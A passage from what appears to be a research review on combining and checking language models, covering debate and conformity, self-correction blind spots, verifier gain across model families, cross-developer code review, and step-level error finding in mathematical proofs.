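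The accuracy of the vote among one Llama and two Mistrals fell by 12 points on MMLU, which means that for every hundred questions, the vote changed from right to wrong on 12 more than it changed from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues found that individual debaters also changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

That count alone does not prove that bad arguments are more persuasive, because an accurate model has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. If a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, then changes 10 percent of those to wrong answers and corrects 30 percent of its errors, it loses 8 right answers and gains 6.

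Other results are clearer signs of conformity. Models were more likely to give up a correct answer when fewer of the other debaters agreed with it. Some models kept a correct answer in the first round but gave it up in the second. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the debaters that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This did not noticeably reduce the number of correct answers they gave up, and in many cases the number rose.

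### Why small models may do better without discussion

*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also tested debate between different models. Yilun Du, the lead author of the original debate paper, is a co-author. With DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, discussion-based methods, including debate, mostly beat the best single model, by up to 2 percent. With three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B, debate did worse than the best of them answering alone.

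| Method, with the smaller models | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, answering once | 56.8 | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Best single model, self-consistency | 58.0 | 42.4 | 86.8 |
| Debate | 51.6 | 36.8 | 80.8 |
| SLM-MUX, no discussion | 61.8 | 42.1 | 87.8 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to groupthink, in which small models reinforce each other's wrong reasoning. This fits how the weakest debaters behaved in the logic puzzles. But the scores alone can't show whether groupthink caused the losses or whether including weaker models was enough, since even a plain vote among models of unequal ability often scores lower than the best model alone.

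Their alternative, SLM-MUX, combines models without having them read each other's text. Each model answers the same question three times, and the system picks the answer from the most consistent model. If two models are equally consistent, it uses the answer from the one that did better on a separate set of graded questions. The method fails when a model is consistently wrong, and adding models makes it more common for such a model to conflict with the others. On GPQA, accuracy peaked with two models.

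SLM-MUX did better than a vote over the same number of responses from the same models. With two responses from each model, it led by 4.5 points on MATH, 5.9 on GPQA and 4.4 on GSM8K. Some of this lead probably comes from having information about which model to trust when there is a tie. When each method used its best number of responses, the leads shrank to 0.3, 1.2 and 2.2 points.

### Can a better debate recover the correct answers?

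One proposed remedy is to mix models with different strengths. Wu and colleagues found that mixed groups of strong models did modestly better than groups of copies of one model, but results for GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral show that mixing can also hurt performance. None of these experiments shows that a mixed debate does better than collecting the same number of independent answers from the same models.

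Another possibility is to show only the arguments and hide how many debaters support each answer. This might reduce conformity, especially as extra copies of an answer can sway an aggregator even when they add no information. The experiments described here did not test this directly. In the closest variant, Du and colleagues replaced the other debaters' responses with a single summary, which improved the results. But a summary can still reveal which answer is most popular, and it also shortens the text that a debater has to read. Wu and colleagues found that showing the debaters' confidence scores made no clear difference.

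Choi and colleagues tried to make debates preserve correct answers. If debaters kept every correct answer they found, Qwen's average would rise to more than 82 percent, but doing this requires the answer key. Their practical versions use the majority answer instead. In one, a debater keeps its answer if it matches the majority, and in the other, it adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was 76.3 percent, slightly below the 76.9 percent that a vote without debate achieved with a third as many responses.

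These rules cannot help when the majority is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for deciding when to overturn the majority. In its experiments, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 of them, and the lone debater was right on 175 of those. Choosing correctly in every split would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

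Minority Sentinel uses 22 signals from the debate to check whether the majority is unreliable. They include who changed position, whether the lone debater introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. A program that combines many small decision trees learns from graded debates how these signals relate to the correct answer. It overturns the majority vote only when it estimates a fairly high probability that the minority is right.

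The program overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.7 percentage points of a possible 10. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided by itself, it overturned 70 votes correctly and 94 incorrectly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the program still gained 1.4 points, so most of the useful information came from how the debaters behaved.

The 1.7-point gain is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues chose how cautious to make the program on each benchmark using the same results they report. With one setting for all the benchmarks, also chosen after seeing the results, the gain was 1.1 points. They also measured the gain against the vote after the debate, which already required nine responses per question, so it is unclear whether a vote over nine independent responses would have done better.

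The strongest debater alone might have done better too. On GSM8K, Minority Sentinel raised the group's accuracy from 70.8 to about 79 percent, its largest gain on any benchmark. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini, one of the same three debaters, solved 93.2 percent of GSM8K problems alone. The two studies sampled different problems, but GPT-4o-mini's lead over the group is much larger than any gain from the overturning rule.

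## Does a model catch another model's errors better than its own?

A model may leave an error in its own work because it can't recognise the error or because it never looks for one. Giving the work to another model might solve either problem, but it usually changes three things at once: the reviewer starts with a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the work; it is a different model; and it is often a stronger one. Few experiments change only one of the three.

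### What happened when models reviewed their own answers

Some early papers reported large gains from having a model review and revise its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these results had depended on the answer key. The experimenters stopped the process as soon as the model had the right answer, so the model got another try after every wrong answer and could never change a right one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent.

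Huang and colleagues then tested the model without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using that review. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
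| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

When a strong model reviews its own answers, it has few errors to fix and many correct answers it could spoil. GPT-4 first solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems, so a perfect review could have fixed only nine answers. After two reviews, it had 178 right. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA is probably simpler to explain, since the wrong options often look relevant and an instruction to look for problems may push the model to switch to one.

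Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0 percent to 43.5, 46.5 or 58.0 percent after one review, depending on which of three wordings of that instruction it received. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

### Unable to see the error, or not looking for it?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct themselves even when they have the ability. It places the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own response, which the model then continues. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model replied that 3 was wrong and that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own response.

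Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 28 percent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions, mistakes inserted into GSM8K solutions, and real mistakes from another collection of model-written solutions.

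Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7 percent of the time when an error was placed in its own response. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8 percent, slightly above the 84.3 percent it reached with reasoning on. The models could correct these errors, but nothing triggered the correction until "Wait" was added.

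Training data may explain why. In the ordinary instruction data that Tsui examined, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two of the three collections of reasoning data, the medians are 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Models already trained for reasoning had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own response.

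"Wait" may help less in practice, for two reasons. First, all of Tsui's test items contain an error, so the results don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer, as happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Second, the tested models hadn't made the inserted errors themselves. When Tsui moved errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have needed a different trigger.

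### Measuring what a verifier adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models on a much larger scale, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Three of the nine tasks were program-generated puzzles: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, in which a solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The other six were AIME, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, GPQA and two parts of MMLU, one on science and one on social science.

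Each verifier read a problem and a solution, reasoned about them, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. The instructions always presented the solution as a student's answer, even if the verifier had written it. A model checking its own work therefore had a fresh context and was told the work was someone else's, as in the more favorable half of Tsui's experiment.

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain to measure the benefit (accuracy among accepted solutions minus the solver's own accuracy). If the solver's accuracy is a, and the verifier accepts a share t of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones, then

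gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a.

In the earlier example, the solver is right 60 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, which gives a gain of 0.22. If the verifier accepted 80 percent of wrong solutions instead, the gain would be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) − 0.6, or about 0.03.

The gain depends on the ratio t/f, because a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by this ratio. The ratio is 3 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. A verifier that accepts everything has a ratio of 1 and a gain of zero, but if the solver is right 90 percent of the time, so are that verifier's verdicts. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a verifier's usefulness.

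The formula also predicts how much a solver improves by retrying until the verifier accepts a solution. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with higher verifier gain improved more, and the predicted and actual improvements matched more closely as the number of attempts rose. But the formula can overstate the improvement in overall accuracy. If a solver always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong, more attempts leave its accuracy at 60 percent, however good the verifier is, though the verifier can still show which answers to trust.

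### Why strong models gained little from checking themselves

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, the best solvers in the study, gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

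Lu and colleagues attribute this to these models already checking their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually already missed the errors left in its solutions during one check, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to find them. However, counting phrases doesn't show whether the checks were any good. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer.

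The pattern is partly arithmetic. When a strong model checks its own answers, fewer of them are wrong, so the same checking error rates bring a smaller gain. Its remaining errors also tend to be on harder questions, which could raise its false acceptance rate even if it had no special difficulty checking its own work.

The effect of similarity is harder to attribute to other causes. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close two models' solutions were. Among pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and their gains were lower. The result held when they instead measured similarity by the probability each verifier assigned to a solver's text, minus that solver's average over all verifiers. Subtracting the average in effect compares verifiers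 on the same solver's work, so differences between solvers can't explain the result, although differences in the verifiers' strength might.

Lu and colleagues counted DeepSeek and Qwen as separate families, but the DeepSeek models in their study were Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Some of the pairs they classed as "different families" were therefore closely related, so the advantage of an unrelated verifier could be larger than the averages they report.

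Post-training reduced the Qwen3 models' gain from checking their own work but increased their gain from checking the work of other model families. The gain from self-checking may have fallen because post-training also raised the models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4 points, which left less room for improvement. The solvers from other families stayed the same, so the larger gain from checking them came from the Qwen3 models becoming better verifiers of other models' work.

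Checking produced higher gains on mathematics and logic problems (AIME, GSM8K, Sudoku and 3SAT) than on the factual tests, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Gains were also low for matrix multiplication, since the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

Training can improve checking directly. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions, then had them judge a DeepSeek model's solutions. Training to solve left the smallest model's accuracy at judging almost unchanged, at 46 percent, while training to judge raised it to 62 percent. The largest model, with 7 billion weights, did about equally well after either kind of training, at 69 and 70 percent. The models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them.

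### Is a fresh context enough?

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as verifiers of answers to questions about medical images. Each verifier worked in a fresh context and judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that would accept half of another model's comparable errors would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

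A model may miss its own errors for reasons other than favoritism. Its errors fall on questions that it finds hard, and it may misread the image the same way twice. When the models answered these questions again without seeing the wrong answer, 79.0 percent of the new answers matched it or were compatible with it. Hiding the earlier answer in a fresh context does not correct the misreading.

A narrower check worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model turn the disagreement between two answers into one specific question about the image, then answer it without seeing either original answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the false acceptances but also withdrew 12.1 percent of the correct ones.

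Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested fresh contexts on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total. Claude and three outside models reviewed the items under ten conditions, in 900 sessions.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. Claude scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7 percent, significantly below the fresh session.

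### A different model or a stronger one?

In Song's main result, two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7 percent). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7 percent). All the reviewers saw only the work, not the original request.

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the items where both sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review from each model found 82. The difference was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so Song's experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

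A weaker outside reviewer did no better than a fresh Claude session, which scored 28.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight model in the test, scored 27.0 percent when it saw only the work and 24.0 percent when it also saw the request. It tended to raise few false alarms but found only 20 to 24 percent of the planted errors.

The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. On code, Claude scored 40.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 when both saw only the work. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7. Each figure comes from ten items, and Song didn't test the differences for significance. Outside reviewers also tended to object wrongly that a tool or feature used in the work did not exist, perhaps because their training data didn't cover it.

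Song's scoring may have favored the outside reviewers. A program credited a finding partly by comparing its words with Korean descriptions of the planted errors, and in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in English. The 56.7 and 42.7 percent figures are also the highest for each kind of pair. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the planted errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

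The experiment is also a weak test of whether Claude overlooks its own misconceptions. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors deliberately in separate sessions, so a fresh Claude session has no particular reason to miss them. The experiment does show what share of these known errors each pair of reviewers finds.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested verifiers on errors that the solvers made naturally. Small models such as Qwen2.5-7B answered each mathematics problem four times. When the answers differed, a verifier read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts, and marked each solution sound or flawed. A fixed rule then either chose an answer whose solution was marked sound or kept the majority answer. The verifier was either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning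 model from OpenAI. Both received the same instructions and solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; JEEBench is drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| The solver checks its own solutions | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks them | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses freely, without the form | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
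| Oracle selection | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Changing the verifier turned a loss into a gain on all three tests, although the loss on JEEBench could be chance. The change is explained by the ratio t/f, the factor by which a verdict that a solution is sound multiplies the odds that its answer is right. On a development set, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7 percent of the time. The lone answer's odds must therefore rise about 32-fold to overtake the majority's. On GSM8K, the ratio was only 1.6 when a solver judged its own solution, compared with 47.5 when gpt-oss-120b was the verifier.

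The solvers often considered the relevant condition but still approved a solution that misused it. In one problem, someone earned $4 for each time they mowed a lawn after the first four. The solver quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that included payment for every mowing. In 83 percent of 41 similar checks, the solver discussed the misused condition but accepted the wrong solution anyway. A trigger such as "Wait" would not obviously help, because the solver was already checking.

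An outside model, gpt-oss-120b, helped, but it differed from the solvers in family, size and reasoning training, and Agrawal and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered. They also didn't measure how well it would do answering the original problems itself. Half the problems were altered versions, included only if gpt-oss-120b had solved them, which could favor it. On the unaltered half, its checking still gained 2.8 to 6.7 points over the vote.

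A verifier's strength may not be the only thing that determines how much it helps. Lu and colleagues' same-family pairs included large models checking the work of much smaller ones, yet the average gain was lower than for pairs from different families. However, the two comparisons used different solvers. A cleaner test would compare two equally able verifiers, one from the solver's family and one from another, on the same solutions, then repeat the comparison with stronger verifiers.

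### Code review across developers

In March 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets its coding agent, Codex, review work inside Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool. Daniel Vaughan's *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) describes the plugin's adversarial review command, which has Codex review Claude's code skeptically. One developer quoted there found that Claude more often notices big-picture problems, while Codex more often notices problems with correctness and code quality. That is one person's impression, but it fits Song's finding that different reviewers find partly different errors.

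GitHub, the code-hosting company, introduced a similar reviewer called Rubber Duck in its Copilot command-line tool in April 2026. When a Claude model does the work, a GPT model looks for missed details, doubtful assumptions and edge cases. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work is still limited by the blind spots from its training. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main model can submit plans and tests for review as well as code, so the reviewer may catch a bad design before anyone builds on it. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for GPT models and upgraded the reviewer for Claude models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

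GitHub tested the first version on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming problems from real projects. *GitHub Copilot's New 'Rubber Duck' Feature Uses GPT to Review Claude's Work*, published by VibecodedThis, reports that Claude Sonnet with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet and Anthropic's stronger model, Opus. The size of the improvement depends on the size of that gap, so if Opus led by four points, the reviewer added about three. The figure also doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different developer's model, since GPT-5.4 may be stronger than Sonnet and any second review might have helped. Having a fresh Sonnet session and a fresh Opus session review the same work would help separate these effects.

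## How well can a model find the faulty step in a long argument?

When a reviewer names the faulty step, the solver can keep everything before it and redo the rest, instead of searching the whole argument for the error. In the standard test, a verifier must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Chain B of the coat problem first goes wrong at step 1 (counting from 0), where it takes the discount from the old price. A verifier that answers 0 fails the test, even though it has correctly rejected the chain.

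### A score that rewards neither suspicion nor trust

Suppose a test has 80 flawed solutions and 20 valid ones. A verifier that rejects all of them makes the right decision 80 percent of the time without reading a word. Zheng and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately on the flawed solutions (r) and the valid ones (v), and take the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2rv / (r + v).

The verifier that rejects everything has v = 0 and scores 0. One that locates 90 percent of the errors but accepts only 30 percent of the valid solutions scores 45, and one that manages 60 percent on each scores 60. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure balanced F1 because ordinary F1, which Song used to score reviews, has a different formula. Balanced accuracy, the average of r and v, is higher than balanced F1 whenever r and v differ. The verifier with 90 and 30 percent scores 60 on balanced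 accuracy, and one that rejects everything scores 50 if the test requires only acceptance or rejection.

### From word lists to competition mathematics

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test using 2,186 reasoning chains in which Google's PaLM 2 sorted words, tracked shuffled objects and did similar tasks. On four of the five tasks, annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was. The best model, GPT-4, judged only 52.9 percent of the chains correctly.

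Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its mistakes were. It rewrote the faulty step, continued from there, and corrected 18 to 44 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they pointed it to a random step instead, it corrected only 5 to 22 percent.

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published a year later, contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. GPT-4o scored a balanced F1 of 61.9. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained for long reasoning, scored 87.9, and its score fell much less than GPT-4o's on the hardest problems.

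### When strong models write the solutions

The solvers in ProcessBench were weak by later standards, so their mistakes may be easier to spot. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). About 78 percent of the resulting samples are open-ended, so a verifier can't pass by remembering the final answer.

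Annotators, most of them with advanced training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked 1,080 as correct and 780 as wrong. To count as correct, a step had to be both true and justified, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong. The last step of chain B would therefore be marked wrong, even though its subtraction is right.

The solutions usually went wrong in the middle, after a few steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. The table shows the balanced F1 of seven of the 29 verifiers on three tasks.

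| Verifier | Judge every step | Accept or reject the solution | Name the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. The weak verifiers failed here because they accepted almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-strength verifier, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

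Strong verifiers did better when they had to label every step and a program then picked out the first one labeled wrong. This raised GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the scores of several weaker models. Longer reasoning also helped. The score of gpt-oss-120b at judging steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Voting over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

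Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, the three solvers judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the comparison favors the verifier, because a model that marks every step correct agrees with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were right, and so ties with the solver without checking anything.

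### The newest scores on proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 on 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. All figures in the table are percentages except the balanced F1 scores.

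| Verifier | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1 | 26.7 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

In the last column, a verdict counts only if another model judges that the verifier's explanation matches the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the flawed proofs but adequately explained the flaw in only 55 percent of all the flawed proofs. Its explanation was therefore wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

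These proofs are harder to judge than average because Kong and colleagues dropped the ones that were trivial to judge and kept those on which one model's repeated verdicts disagreed. The error rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set of proofs.

On 31 problems that the models both solved and checked, better provers rejected more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but proving skill correlated only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21). GPT-5.5, the best prover, was too strict. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, it treated things like conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors.

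### Repeating the error, or quietly repairing it

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked at how verifiers come to accept flawed proofs. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded from 0 to 7, and counted only a 7 as correct. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' false acceptance rates were 13.3 points higher on average than those of the two leading models, while the average difference in false rejection rates was only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call a false acceptance a false negative. Kong and colleagues call it a false positive.)

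They describe two common failures. In one, the verifier repeats the flawed step and approves it. Suppose a proof infers a − c > b − d from a > b and c > d. A verifier that copies out this step may find that it reads well, but the step is invalid, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 0 but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. In the other failure, the verifier repairs the proof without noticing. If a proof leaves out a case, the verifier works out that case itself and then accepts the proof as complete.

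Prompt wording had a large effect. Instructing models to check each step strictly brought false acceptances close to zero for most of them, but it also made them reject many valid proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points.

Naik and colleagues then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120b to the real errors in 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts. For all but 3 of the proofs, at least one prompt exposed the error. (The paper's introduction puts the number missed at 5.) The prompt that encouraged the most suspicion exposed only 108 errors by itself. Another prompt used the model's habit of repairing proofs by telling it to fix the proof and to reject it if it needed fixing.

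This shows that the model can recognise nearly all of these errors, but not that it can pick out valid proofs. The search used the same 140 proofs as the final count, and another model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified the errors in them. With individual prompts, the model rejected up to 37 percent of valid proofs. If it independently rejected 20 percent of valid proofs with each of 12 prompts, it would reject 93 percent of them at least once.

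For practical use, Naik and colleagues built a different set of 12 calls, in which one general prompt runs five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. On the largest of the three collections, gpt-oss-120b had false acceptance and false rejection rates of about 14 percent each, although 200 of that collection's 1,000 proofs had also been used to tune the prompts. As with voting, repeated calls help more when they don't all fail in the same way, and running the best single prompt 12 times did less well than the mixed set. Merging all the prompts into one also did less well.

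### Turning strictness up and down

Many changes to a verifier reduce missed mistakes but increase false alarms, or the reverse. For instance, when Tyen and colleagues asked models about each step separately, the models found more mistakes but accepted fewer valid chains, perhaps because each extra question is another chance to flag a correct step as wrong.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found a way to adjust this trade-off inside the model. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which shape what it writes next. Zhou and colleagues collected flawed solutions that the same verifier sometimes caught and sometimes accepted. They then compared its hidden states at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step. Subtracting the average state before a false acceptance from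 the average state before a correct rejection gives a direction, d. Moving a hidden state h along d makes the verifier stricter:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

Here α sets the strength of the push, and ‖h‖ is the length of the original hidden state, which the formula preserves. Zhou and colleagues also computed a similar direction from valid solutions, and pushing along it makes the verifier more lenient.

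On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict direction cut Qwen3-8B's false acceptances by up to a third, and the lenient direction cut its false rejections by up to 56.5 percent. Reducing one kind of error increased the other to some extent. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues give, the stricter verifier also identified the arithmetic mistake. They suspect that the verifier leans toward a verdict before it writes its assessment, and that the assessment then mostly justifies that verdict.

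A refined version first uses the hidden states to estimate whether the solution is likely to be valid, then chooses the direction. With this method, the trained verifier FARE-20B located 37.3 percent of errors on Hard2Verify, up from 28.5 percent, and accepted 81.0 percent of valid solutions, up from 76.2 percent, so the method did not just trade one kind of error for another. It needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.5.

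### How process reward models differ from prompted verifiers

The verifiers described so far are mostly general models prompted to write an assessment. Developers train a *process reward model* on solutions with labelled steps. It typically scores each step without writing anything, and a cutoff turns the scores into verdicts.

Human labels are expensive, so developers often label steps automatically. For Math-Shepherd, one of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, a solver continues from a given step many times, and the step's label depends on how often the solver reaches the right answer. An invalid step can therefore get a good label if it tends to lead to the right answer. The false rule in chain C, that a price cut after a price rise restores the old price, would get a very good one because it leads straight to $80. The labels also depend on which solver is used.

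Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatic labels, scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a model of similar size that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports very low scores for a model trained on automatic labels, and concludes that labelled steps remain particularly important for this task. The benefit of good labels may not extend to harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

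Training can work well when the verifier also learns to explain its verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs and 1,200 repaired ones, rewarding it both for correct verdicts and for explanations that matched the experts'. On 94 proofs held back from training, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The score rose to 82.1 when a proof was accepted only if it passed all eight of the trained model's checks. The training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, so the model's lead over GPT-5.5 could be smaller on new problems.

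### How often right answers rest on faulty chains

Zheng and colleagues' annotators also checked solutions with correct final answers. They found at least one error in 3.5 percent of these solutions on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four collections. No solver was much worse than the rest.

A missing justification counted as an error, so some of these chains were incomplete rather than false. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30 percent of all the solutions because the annotators failed to agree on them. The solvers date from 2024, but Mang and colleagues found all six of their kinds of flawed success in a newer model, a version of Qwen3-4B that had been rewarded for its final answers. On hard problems, then, a matching answer is weak evidence that a careful reader would find no error in the reasoning.

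### Checking a long proof in pieces
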